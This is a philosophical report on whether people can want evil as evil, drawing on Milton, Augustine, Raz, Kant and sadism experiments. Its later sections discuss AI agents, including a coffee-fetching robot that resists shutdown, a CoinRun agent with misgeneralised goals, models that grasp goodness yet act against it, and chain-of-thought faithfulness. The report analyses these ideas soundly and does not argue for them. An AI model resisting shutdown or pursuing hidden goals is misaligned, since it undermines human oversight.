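Even if the axiom had no exceptions, the error thesis would not follow, because the job really does have the good that the ambitious man sees in it. Raz says that people can see some good in an act and do it while "convinced that they are acting for the lesser good (or the greater evil)".

Davidson's account comes closer to the error thesis, because it traces every weak-willed act to a false judgement. But the weak-willed man reaches that judgement even though he has already considered every reason he knows for keeping silent and concluded that together they outweigh the reasons for speaking.

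## Spite, cruelty and defiance

The man who wants a saucer of mud is baffling because nobody can see what he would get out of it. Defiance, spite and cruelty are easier to understand, but they may be a greater threat to the axiom, because people who act from them sometimes say outright that they want something bad. A defender of the axiom can nearly always name a good that such a person might be after, but it is harder to show that the person has that good in mind.

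When a theorist says that someone does a bad thing for the sake of some good, one rough test is to imagine giving him that good without his having to do the bad thing. For example, an ambitious man who would lie to get a job could be offered the job before he lies. If he still wants to lie, the theorist has probably named the wrong good.

### Milton's Satan

In John Milton's epic poem *Paradise Lost* (1667), Satan has lost a war against God and is on his way to ruin Adam and Eve. He thinks about repenting but can't bear to submit, and says, "Evil, be thou my good."

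Anscombe thought that Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", makes sense. If someone says that the good of something is that it's bad, we can still ask what the good of its being bad is. Satan might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that by choosing evil he keeps "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". We can understand that as a good, which is enough to satisfy the axiom that people want things only because they see some good in them.

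Milton gives Satan motives, so Anscombe didn't have to invent one. Right after saying "Evil, be thou my good," Satan says that evil will at least let him share an empire with God. Earlier, he tells another fallen angel that they will delight in doing ill because it is contrary to God's will. Real admirers of evil can be just as open about its attraction. Taliaferro and Knuths quote Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, who said that darkness is good and named Satan and Darth Vader as examples of power.

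The test gives an odd result for Satan, because we can't offer him an innocent way to get his liberty. He wants to disobey a God who commands only what is good, so he has to do something bad. He wants evil because it is evil, but as a means, like the man who does wrong to test his freedom.

Holmen (2015) objects in *Action and the problem of evil* that the axiom turns Satan into a well-meaning fool who mistakes cruelty for goodness. But this confuses the axiom with the error thesis. Satan can see liberty in rebellion without thinking that rebellion is right, and in the same speech he admits that God deserved better from him.

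### Spite

Later in the poem, Satan says he doesn't expect to become less miserable. He wants to make others as miserable as he is, even though it will make things worse for him. This is the form of spite in which someone accepts harm to himself in order to harm another person.

In a spiteful version of the rumour, the man can't get his colleague's job, and he knows that an investigation will uncover his own thefts. He tells the story anyway, so that they will both be out of work.

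A defender would most obviously suggest that he wanted equality, since she had more than he did and now neither of them has anything. Suppose the manager instead offers him a post as good as hers. If he accepts and keeps quiet, equality may well have been what he wanted. If he still wants her dismissed, it wasn't, and the defender has to suggest another good, perhaps that she would get the suffering he thinks she deserves, or that he would enjoy seeing her suffer. If he denies all this and says only that he wants her to lose her job, the defender is guessing at what good he sees in it.

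Some experimental evidence suggests that inequality matters to spiteful people. In 2001 the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported a laboratory game in which players could pay to destroy one another's money. Most players destroyed some, and richer players tended to lose more. The players may have disliked inequality, but they may also have been envious, and some may have expected others to destroy their money. The amounts destroyed don't show what good the players saw in destroying the money.

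### Cruelty

A man who torments a dog because he enjoys watching it suffer is an easier case for the axiom, because pleasure has long been considered a good. He would probably say himself that he does it for pleasure.

But, like the boy who stole the pears, he may feel pleasure only because he got what he already wanted. Suppose we offer the man a pill that would give him the same pleasure without hurting the dog. If he takes it, he was after the pleasure. If he refuses because he wants the dog to suffer, then pleasure doesn't fully explain what he wants. A defender could suggest that he enjoys having power over the animal, but we could ask the same question about that enjoyment.

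Even a man who refuses the pill might not want evil because it is evil. He wants suffering, which is bad, but he may not care whether causing it is wrong. If someone convinced him that tormenting dogs was permissible, he would carry on. The perverse man with the rumour, by contrast, would lose interest if he learned that slander was permissible, because only its wrongness attracted him.

### Self-harm as punishment

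Self-harm seems to be a clear case of wanting something bad. Taliaferro and Knuths draw on the philosopher Richard Kraut's suggestion that some people who harm themselves regard the harm as a punishment, and so as fitting.

Someone who thinks she deserves to be miserable may want to be miserable. This is a problem for Socrates' argument in the *Meno*, which assumes that nobody wants that. Her case is still consistent with the axiom, because the good a person sees in something doesn't have to be good for that person. She may also be wrong about what she deserves, in which case a mistaken judgement about the good does explain the harm.

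People who harm themselves differ in whether they see a good in doing so. In a 2007 review of 18 studies, the psychologist David Klonsky found strong evidence that some people harm themselves as a punishment, but relieving painful feelings was a more common reason. It would therefore often be wrong to explain self-harm by a belief that the punishment is deserved, though relief is also a good.

### Raz's Luciferian

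In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) argues that acting because something is bad, insofar as it is possible, does not contradict the axiom. He distinguishes two meanings of "acting because it is bad".

It could mean that the person is motivated by the features that make an act bad. The man who torments the dog is an example, since its suffering both attracts him and makes his act wrong. Raz accepts that people have such motives, but points out that a motive can produce an act without being the person's reason for it. Suppose a woman injures a man by accident. His desire for revenge leads him to believe that she did it deliberately, and he retaliates. Raz calls this a masking belief, because it hides the man's real motive from him.

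Saying that someone does something because it's bad could also mean that he takes its badness as a reason to do it. This is harder for Raz to allow, because he thinks a reason for an act is something that makes it worth doing. If someone who has never thought about what reasons are says he is doing something because it's bad, Raz thinks we have to interpret him differently. He may mean that it is bad for someone he enjoys hurting, or that people will think it bad and he wants to shock them.

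Raz makes an exception for a person he calls a Luciferian. This person understands that badness can't make an act worth doing, and he wants to defy that limit, rather like someone who tries to add one to one without getting two. Raz thinks we can understand this ambition even though nobody can fully achieve it. He offers two accounts of what happens when the Luciferian acts:

- He comes to believe, irrationally, that his own choice has turned badness into a reason, and he acts on this belief. The axiom then needs an exception for people like him.
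- His urge to defy the limit produces the act, and the belief that badness is a reason only lets him think he has succeeded. It is a masking belief. He acts intentionally but for no reason, and Raz thinks the axiom can stand.

Raz's version of the axiom is compatible with either account, because he allows for unusual cases. One is that of Perry Smith, who killed a man during a robbery in Kansas in 1959. In Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, Smith says he thought his victim was a very nice gentleman "right up to the moment I cut his throat". Raz suggests that Smith may have had little control over what he was doing.

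The strict axiom, which allows no exceptions, handles this case less well. If an urge produced the Luciferian's act and the belief was only a disguise, he acted intentionally, but not because of any good he saw in the act. A defender of the strict axiom would do better to say that the Luciferian values defiance, as Milton's Satan does. That may be true, but Raz describes an urge, and people can have an urge to do something without seeing any good in it.

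Shortly before Raz's paper appeared, Holmen objected to explanations that treat evil people as fools or as ill, an objection that applies to the account on which the Luciferian deceives himself. His main argument builds on Setiya's point that seeing some good in an act doesn't explain how people know what they are doing without watching themselves. Holmen thinks this self-knowledge is what makes an act intentional, and that a person could have it while causing suffering for its own sake. Defenders of the axiom can reply to both Holmen and Setiya that seeing some good may still be necessary even if it isn't sufficient.

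Holmen concludes that whether anyone really wills evil in this way is a question for empirical research.

### Kant on the diabolical will

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought he could answer the question without such research. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he denies that human beings can have a diabolical will, which would do evil because it is evil.

Kant's reason is that every choice needs an incentive, and human beings have only two basic kinds. One is respect for the moral law, which even the worst person keeps because he can't stop recognising the law's authority over him. The other is self-love, which includes his desires and his wish to be happy. People do wrong when they put self-love first and obey the moral law only when it suits them. The ambitious man, for example, would rather get the job honestly, but he wants the job more than he wants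 to be honest.

Kant calls envy and pleasure in other people's misfortunes "diabolical vices" when they become extreme. But he traces them to people's habit of comparing themselves with others and their fear of being worse off, which is close to the explanation of spite as a concern for equality.

Kant may be right that nobody can stop recognising the moral law, but this doesn't rule out a diabolical will. A person can defy only an authority he recognises, and the young Augustine enjoyed stealing pears partly because he knew it was forbidden. To rule out a diabolical will, Kant also has to claim that human beings have only two incentives, respect for the law and self-love. If self-love covers only a person's own happiness and advantage, someone might also want to break the law for the sake of breaking it. If it covers everything a person might want apart from doing his duty, the claim is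 true but doesn't rule out such a person, because his desire to break the law counts as self-love.

### Wrongdoers who think they are right

In 1990 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people to write about a time when someone had made them angry and a time when they had made someone else angry. When writing as victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as senseless and its effects as lasting, but when writing as perpetrators, the same people tended to describe their own behaviour as understandable and the incident as over.

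Each person wrote both accounts, so the difference can't be due to perpetrators and victims being different kinds of people. But the participants chose which events to describe, and these were ordinary quarrels. Baumeister later drew on accounts of much worse acts in his book *Evil* (1997). He argued that victims often see pure malice in people who think they had good reasons, and that only a minority of perpetrators enjoy doing harm.

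The accounts are good evidence that wrongdoers can usually name something in favour of what they did. They are weaker evidence that the wrongdoers were thinking of it at the time, because people who have hurt someone want to look reasonable, and people's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable. Victims also have reasons to distort the story.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai make the stronger claim in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it feel they ought to. A father may beat his son to teach him obedience, and a man may kill his sister because he thinks his family's honour requires it. Fiske and Rai think such people are trying to create, protect or repair what they see as the right kind of relationship.

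If Fiske and Rai are right, a great many violent people resemble the man who sincerely believes he ought to report his colleague, except that they are mistaken about morality and not just about the facts. This would support the error thesis for a large share of violent wrongs. But Fiske and Rai rely mainly on examples from history, anthropology and other research. These show that people have thought many kinds of violence right, but they aren't a representative sample of violent acts, so they can't show that *most* violence is like this. Even if most of it is, the rest could include people who know that they are doing wrong.

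Someone can also enjoy hurting a person and think the victim deserves it. Sassenrath, Keller and Stöckle, in *I Like It Because It Hurts You*, found that people who take pleasure in others' pain are more likely to blame victims of bullying and sexual assault. The first four studies were online questionnaires with 2,653 participants, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. This correlation doesn't show whether the belief that a victim deserves it is a sincere judgement that makes the suffering enjoyable or a masking belief of the kind Raz describes.

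### Bugs, noise and pleasure

Psychologists use the term "everyday sadism" when people who may have no criminal record or psychiatric diagnosis tend to enjoy cruelty. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments on this tendency, each with usable data from 71 psychology students.

In one experiment, students chose between killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the killing machine was a coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Nineteen students chose to kill, 19 to help, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure the ice water.

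Students with higher sadism scores made crueller choices. A rise of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill the bugs, after adjusting for sex, fear of bugs and other personality traits. But the estimate was very imprecise, and it wasn't statistically significant without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't. Buckels and colleagues measured pleasure only after the task, and they suggest the difference might partly reflect disappointment among sadistic students who had chosen something else.

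The other experiment tested whether sadistic people would work for a chance to hurt someone innocent. Students played a computer game against a fictitious opponent. Whenever they won a round, they could blast the opponent with noise, though the opponent never chose to blast them. Of the 71 students, 32 could do this without any extra work, and among them sadism and psychopathy (a trait involving callousness and impulsiveness) each predicted louder and longer blasts. The other 39 first had to count letters in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text, a dull task they could skip by sparing the opponent.

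Buckels and colleagues conclude that only the sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person. The evidence for this is thin. Sadism was correlated with how often students did the dull task (r = 0.40), but once the researchers allowed for sex and other dark traits, the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Judging by the reported statistics, that analysis may have included only 27 of the 39 students.

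Later work supports the general finding that some people enjoy doing harm. David Chester, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, summarised experiments in which participants chose how much harsh noise or hot sauce to give someone. Those with sadistic tendencies were more aggressive, often as much towards innocent people as towards people who had insulted them. In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024), Jill Lobbestael, Baumeister and two colleagues gave 120 people in the Netherlands a bug-grinding task and a noise task, though they did not exactly repeat the 2013 experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* that 11% of participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20% after blasting noise. Coldhearted people enjoyed the grinding more but didn't grind more bugs.

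It is less clear that sadism is a separate trait from psychopathy. *Psychopathy and Sadism* (Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies with 12,302 participants, many of them prisoners or patients. It reports an overall correlation between the two traits of only 0.24, but the studies varied widely. Outside prisons and clinics, one estimate of the correlation, corrected for measurement error, was between 0.94 and 0.98. FORRT's *The next distinction without a difference*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication of the finding that sadism and psychopathy questionnaires measure the same thing. If they do, the claim that sadism predicts cruelty independently of psychopathy is in doubt, but the finding that some people enjoyed hurting others is not.

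These experiments can't find someone who wants evil and sees no good in it, partly because they use questionnaires to identify sadists. Participants say whether they agree with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" and "I enjoy hurting people". Anyone who agrees sees some good in hurting people, namely excitement or enjoyment. A person who did wrong purely because it was wrong, without enjoying it, could get a low score for sadism.

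The experiments also don't show whether people are drawn to an act's wrongness or to the suffering it causes. Researchers could separate the two by offering people a choice between two harmless acts, identical except that one is against the rules. The perverse man would want only the forbidden one. But so would someone who enjoys breaking rules or wants to prove that nobody can stop him, and we couldn't identify the motive from the choice alone.

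## Which agents the axiom can apply to

So far this report has discussed only human wrongdoers and a few angels. Aristotle and Aquinas also applied the axiom to plants and planets, and we can ask whether it applies to a computer program that pursues goals. The answer depends on whether the axiom is a claim about the nature of things, about intentional action, or about how we make sense of one another.

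### Three readings

Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, argues that modern philosophers defend and attack the axiom without its original foundation. They treat it as a psychological claim about intention. Aristotle and Aquinas derived that claim from a metaphysical one, which rests on their account of change. Every change takes a thing from what it could be to what it actually is, as when a bean grows into a plant. The argument is then short:

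1. Every action aims at making something actual.
2. What is good for a thing is to be fully actual as the kind of thing it is.
3. So every action aims at something good.

The axiom can apply to things without minds, because what Aquinas calls natural appetite doesn't require one. He compares things that can't set their own ends to an arrow that an archer aims. People set their own ends, so they can misjudge what is good.

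Willows rightly points out that Velleman's objection, that people can want a thing without judging it good, does not count against the metaphysical reading. But this also means that the reading explains little about how a wrong act seems to the person who does it. Willows answers this difficulty by arguing that appetite, the power that moves animals and people, is always directed towards goodness, so any favourable attitude is also a perception of goodness. But a bean tends towards its good without perceiving anything, so being directed towards the good does not entail perceiving it. The argument therefore needs a further premise about minds.

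On the psychological reading, anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in the act, so the axiom can apply only to agents to whom things can seem good. Setiya, whom Willows quotes, concedes that human beings may act this way by nature, but denies that being a rational agent requires it. If he is right, the axiom could be true of people and false of some other intelligent agent.

On the interpretive reading, the axiom is a rule for explaining behaviour. Anscombe's listener follows it when he asks what is desirable about a saucer of mud. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out what a stranger believes and wants from behaviour and speech alone. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly described an "intentional stance", in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs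 and desires. On this reading, the axiom can apply to any agent whose behaviour can be successfully explained in this way.

A dog that takes a sausage from the kitchen counter fits the metaphysical reading, since food keeps it alive. It also fits the interpretive reading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we are fairly sure what drives animals, so we can infer what they believe from what they do. It is less clear that the dog fits the psychological reading. It may wait until its owner leaves because it expects a scolding, and may even weigh the scolding against the sausage. But the addict who hates his drug also weighs his options, and that doesn't prove he sees any good in taking it.

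We can compare the dog with two artificial agents. Developers trained the first to play a video game by making it more likely to repeat whatever actions earned points. The second is a language model, a program trained to continue text, connected to tools such as email so that it can act.

| Reading | What it requires | Dog | Reward-trained program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | a tendency towards some completion | applies | applies at most as it does to an arrow | applies at most as it does to an arrow |
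| Psychological | acts can seem good to it | doubtful | no clear sign of this | disputed |
| Interpretive | beliefs and goals explain what it does | applies | applies, though the goal may surprise its developers | applies less securely, because both beliefs and goals are uncertain |

### Intending something without judging it good

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that could cover both people and programs. An agent intends an outcome of its act if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different act would make that other act just as good for the agent. In the paper's first example, Alice waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

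This is a precise version of the test in which the ambitious man is offered the job before he lies. Suppose the promotion is worth 10 to him, the effort of telling the story is worth -1, and silence is worth 0. He is indifferent to his colleague's distress.

| Outcome | Speaking | Silence, with this outcome guaranteed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the promotion | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | yes |
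| She is distressed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | no |

"Just as good" here means at least as good. Silence with a guaranteed promotion beats speaking because he also saves the effort. In the formal version, where the outcomes may be uncertain, the condition compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability:

EU(speaking) ≤ EU(silence, with the outcome fixed as if he had spoken)

The inequality holds for the promotion (9 ≤ 10) but not for the distress (9 ≤ 0). The distress would still be a side effect if he mildly disliked it, say at −2, because speaking would then be worth 7 and silence with the distress guaranteed would be worth −2.

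Her dismissal is different, because it creates the vacancy. If she were going to be dismissed anyway, he could keep quiet and still get the job, so he intends her dismissal as a means. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to acquire the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee.

Sometimes guaranteeing a single outcome would not change the agent's choice. If a higher salary is worth 6 to the man and a grander title is worth 4, speaking is still worth 9. Silence is worth only 6 with the salary guaranteed and 4 with the title guaranteed, so he would speak in either case. With both guaranteed, silence is worth 10, and he would choose it. The full definition therefore lets an agent intend a set of outcomes, provided no smaller set would change the choice, a condition that excludes her distress.

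Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Raz says that Ignatius, who blows up an airliner to destroy some documents, kills the passengers intentionally, but by this definition their deaths are a side effect. Both can be right, because the definition concerns the aim with which someone acts, and Raz is asking what that person does intentionally. Calling something a side effect does not excuse it. Aquinas blamed people for bad effects that regularly accompany what they do.

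Although the definition contains the word "good", it needs only a ranking of outcomes. If we assigned 10 to the colleague's misery and 0 to the promotion, the man would intend her misery. If we assigned 10 to the wrongness of the story, we would be describing the perverse man. A workable definition of intention can therefore leave out the judgement that something is good. These examples don't show that a perverse man could exist, since we can assign any number to anything.

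By contrast, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) translates the moral theory of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth into formal logic for a computer to check. The translation includes a separate axiom that whoever acts on a purpose counts it as good. This axiom supplies the move from wanting something to thinking it good, which Bernard Williams called an "extra step".

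The definition gives an implausible answer for the weak-willed man. Suppose he values the enjoyment of having something to tell at 2 and the wrong of speaking at −5, so that speaking is worth −3 to him and silence 0. If these are his only options, silence is already better, and the smallest set of outcomes that must be guaranteed to make it as good as speaking is empty. The full definition therefore implies that he intends nothing, although he may well speak for the enjoyment. The definition gives sensible answers for agents who do what they rank highest, but restricting it to them is close to assuming the best-judgement claim.

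### Whether a reward is a good

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that needs no numbers. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers then put it in front of the character, the program still ran on to the end, so getting the coin had not been its aim. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

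A program that developers reward for collecting coins may still pursue something else. Smith and colleagues argue that although training reduces a program's error score, the program may not pursue a lower score. In the same way, natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but a dog isn't thinking about descendants when it eats.

If a program really does pursue its reward, it seeks the good in the sense that Ockham found trivial, because its good is whatever it pursues. Seeking the good in a more substantial sense requires a difference between what seems good to the program and what is good. A chess program has something like this difference, since it may rate a position as winning, search further ahead, and lower the rating, much as Socrates wanted the drinker to correct his estimate of the hangover.

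However, the chess program corrects only its estimates of which moves lead to checkmate. It can't be wrong about whether checkmate is worth pursuing, whereas Aristotle thought that vicious people are wrong about which goals are worth pursuing. If an agent can't be right or wrong about its final goal, calling that goal "good" adds nothing to saying that the agent pursues it.

### The network, the character and the episode

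A language model can at least discuss whether a goal is worth having, but it isn't obvious what would hold the resulting view. It could be the network, which is the same for every user; the character that developers have trained it to play, such as a helpful assistant; or a single run of the network, with its own instructions and memory.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to something like the episode, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real enough to hold someone's shopping even though it runs on many machines.

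The network seems the worst candidate. It can produce a villain's lines or a saint's, and Shanahan describes such models as playing a whole distribution of characters at once. If the network wanted everything its characters want, it would want many incompatible things. An episode, such as a single conversation, can have a much more definite aim. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, but when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it simply approved the choice. Another conversation may have no such aim.

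The axiom is about particular acts, so a single episode may be enough for it to apply, but the error thesis needs a longer history. When the man with the rumour did not open the client accounts, we could trace his false belief to his own earlier wish. If a language-model agent sends a manager a false accusation because slander seems acceptable to it, the explanation may be training that took place before the episode. Its character would then be like that of someone with a terrible upbringing. Aristotle held people partly responsible for what seems good to them because their own acts had formed their characters, and that reason would not apply to the agent.

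### Whether these systems have a will

On one view, language models have no will. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that they can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaningful outputs require. If they have no intentions of any kind, neither intellectualism nor voluntarism describes them. A false accusation from a model could then ruin someone without the model misjudging the good or acting from malice. Any misjudgement or malice would be that of the people who built or used the model.

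A common argument for this position is that the system only carries out calculations. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that a brain also consists of mindless parts, and that describing the parts doesn't make a description of the agent false. He proposes three conditions for free will: the system must act on beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. The third condition is met, for example, if the agent would have sent the accusation in similar circumstances with the goal of getting its user promoted, but not without that goal. If the best explanation of a system implies that it meets all three conditions, List thinks it has free will in a practically useful sense. He doesn't claim that any current system does.

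List's argument supports a second position, that some AI systems have goals in a functional sense and a thin version of the axiom applies to them. Other accounts of desire also support this position. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, an agent can desire something without any view of its worth. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost all the theories it surveys.

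This is enough for the interpretive reading, but it doesn't give AI systems the kind of will Scotus described, which can act or not act in exactly the same conditions. List thinks an agent can have alternatives even if underlying processes fully determine what happens. A system that always does what it ranks highest could therefore meet his conditions.

We also have less evidence about a language model's goals than about the dog's. Smith and colleagues say that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, that it readily takes a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, and that researchers disagree about what drives it, if anything does. If we know neither what an agent believes nor what it wants, many combinations of beliefs and goals will fit the same behaviour.

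Ward and colleagues found an example of this problem in GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, which would be like a mistake of fact. Or it may already have known, and given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared. A third possibility is that the word set off a trained refusal, in which case GPT-4 may not have made any judgement that could be mistaken.

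Chalmers calls such states "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which avoids deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide. The thin version of the axiom doesn't require that decision, because a quasi-desire can explain behaviour just as well as a desire can. But the psychological reading is about how an act seems to the agent, so it matters whether anything really seems good to the system.

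A third position is that a system could understand goodness very well and be unmoved by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous, defend this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They are responding to evidence that training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others, which suggests that it has some general concept of goodness. They doubt how reassuring this is, because the concept may differ from real goodness, perhaps by giving too much weight to social consensus, and because a system can have the concept without acting on it. For example, they say ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions itself.

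These doubts have opposite implications for the error thesis. If a system faithfully pursued a distorted idea of goodness, its harmful actions would come from a mistaken judgement about the good, and correcting that idea would help. If it judged correctly but was moved by something else, it would not be making that mistake, and more ethics lessons might change only what it says. Stocker's depressed and disaffected people are a human parallel. Their cases didn't refute the axiom, and these systems need not refute it.

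### An AI that steals pears

In 2026, a contributor to an online forum used Augustine's theft to argue that even a successfully aligned AI, one with the values its makers intended, might do terrible wrong for its own sake. The argument is roughly this:

1. Augustine stole the pears because stealing them was wrong.
2. Only an intelligent mind can do this, since a dog steals pears just to have the pears.
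3. A sufficiently capable AI will be able to think about its values, so it might come to resent them, test them or enjoy violating them.
4. So it might reject the good because it is good, and no evidence about its values could rule this out.

The first step treats Augustine's most striking sentence as his final explanation, but he also considers that he may have wanted a kind of freedom or his friends' approval. The third step is weaker. Someone has to recognise that an act is forbidden before they can want it for that reason, but recognising this doesn't make them want it. Most adults understand that arson is wrong, and this has never tempted them to try it.

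The argument also depends on what "values" means. If an AI's values are whatever it ranks highest, then an AI that breaks a rule for the thrill of it ranks the thrill above the rule, and its makers were wrong about its values. If its values are what it judges to be good, it can act against them, but this is the possibility Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and it doesn't require a love of wrongdoing.

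The forum writer expects someone to say that such an AI was never really aligned, and replies that this makes alignment impossible to test. The reply has some force, because a definition we can apply only after the disaster doesn't help us beforehand. But the writer admits that the pear argument is unfalsifiable too. If no evidence could count against the possibility, we can't tell from the argument whether it is likely or almost negligible.

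An AI could become defiant in a less mysterious way, by imitating the many rebels in the human writing that language models learn from. A model that can play many characters could play Milton's Satan. Its developers could look for that tendency and try to train it away, though they might not succeed.

The writer suggests that Augustine's friends strengthen the comparison, because many copies of an AI can run at once and coordinate. Copies might well do harm together that one copy would not do alone. But Augustine's friends influenced him because he was ashamed to seem innocent in front of them, and we would need a reason to think that copies of a program affect one another in that way.

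The fallen angel, who had nothing to mislead him, is a closer parallel to an AI than the boy is. If the angel could sin just by wanting his own happiness in the wrong way, an AI could also knowingly do wrong without wanting evil as evil. It would only have to want something else more than it wanted to do right, as did the man who slandered his colleague to get her job.

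## Stated reasons and the causes of action in people and AI systems

The axiom that people want only what they see as good is about operative reasons, meaning the considerations or processes that produce an act. But most of the evidence about it consists of stated reasons, such as Augustine's account of why he stole the pears. Language models also write out reasons, often at length, before they act. Both people and models can give reasons that had little to do with what they did.

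### Four cases

Suppose four men have each told the false story that cost a colleague her job, and a friend asks each of them why.

| He names | What moved him | Example | What it means for the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good | a good | He says he wanted her job, and he did. | It fits. |
| a good | something else | He says he wanted her job, but he told the story on an impulse and saw no good in it. | It looks like a fit but may be a counterexample. |
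| evil | a good | He says he did it because it was wrong, but he wanted to impress a ruthless friend. | It looks like a counterexample but fits. |
| evil | something else | He says he did it because it was wrong, and its wrongness was all that attracted him. | It is a counterexample. |

In the last case, the man might instead have acted on an impulse he didn't understand. If so, he was mistaken about himself, and his remark doesn't show that anyone can want evil as evil.

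A man's stated motive neither confirms nor refutes the axiom, whether he names a good or says he wanted evil. Its weight as evidence depends on how often people with different motives say the same thing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 in 100 people who acted for some good name one when asked, and that 90 in 100 who acted for something else also do, because they want to look reasonable. Suppose the rest say they wanted evil. If a man names a good, the odds that he acted for one rise by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If he says he wanted evil, the odds that he acted for something else double, because 10 in 100 of the second group say this and only 5 in 100 of the first. But if those odds were one to a thousand before he spoke, they are still only two to a thousand.

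### How well people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen by the knit or the weave. When the experimenters asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all the shoppers said no. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way.

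In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to about 26% when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed. When they didn't notice, participants explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

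People may not remember much about why they chose one stranger's face over another, since the choice hardly matters to them. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried a similar switch with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed two of the statements each person had rated. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

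These experiments weaken the evidence for the axiom more than the axiom itself. The shoppers were wrong to deny that position mattered, but they may have been right that they chose the stockings that seemed best. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that people compared the pairs one after another, in a way that favoured the last. If so, position made the last pair seem better, and the shoppers chose it because it seemed better, as the axiom implies.

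Choice blindness is harder to explain away, because a reason someone gives for a choice they didn't make can't have produced that choice. The participants presumably had some reason for picking the face they did. But the experiment shows that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation without remembering their real reason, so fluency is not evidence that an explanation is true.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they thought people couldn't report. The critics also reanalysed data from a related experiment and found that participants did have some knowledge of what had influenced them. They proposed studying when people have this knowledge, which seems more useful than asking whether they ever do. It depends partly on how soon people report their thoughts. Researchers who compared what people said while thinking aloud with what they recalled later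 found a good deal of forgetting and fabrication in the recollections. This is another reason to be cautious about Augustine's recollection of the theft.

### Four explanations of a model's harmful act

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts, resembles thinking aloud more than recollection. It is faithful if it describes what drives the answer. Researchers can also return a model to the same point many times, change one thing, and see whether it acts differently, which nobody could do with Augustine.

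If a model writes that an act is wrong and then does it, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What should change the act |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model misjudged the facts, or what was worth doing. | Correcting the mistake |
| Weakness | It judged that it should not act, and acted anyway. | Removing whatever pulled it the other way |
| Malice | It judged the act wrong and chose it, neither carried away nor unaware. | Offering what it wanted without the wrong |
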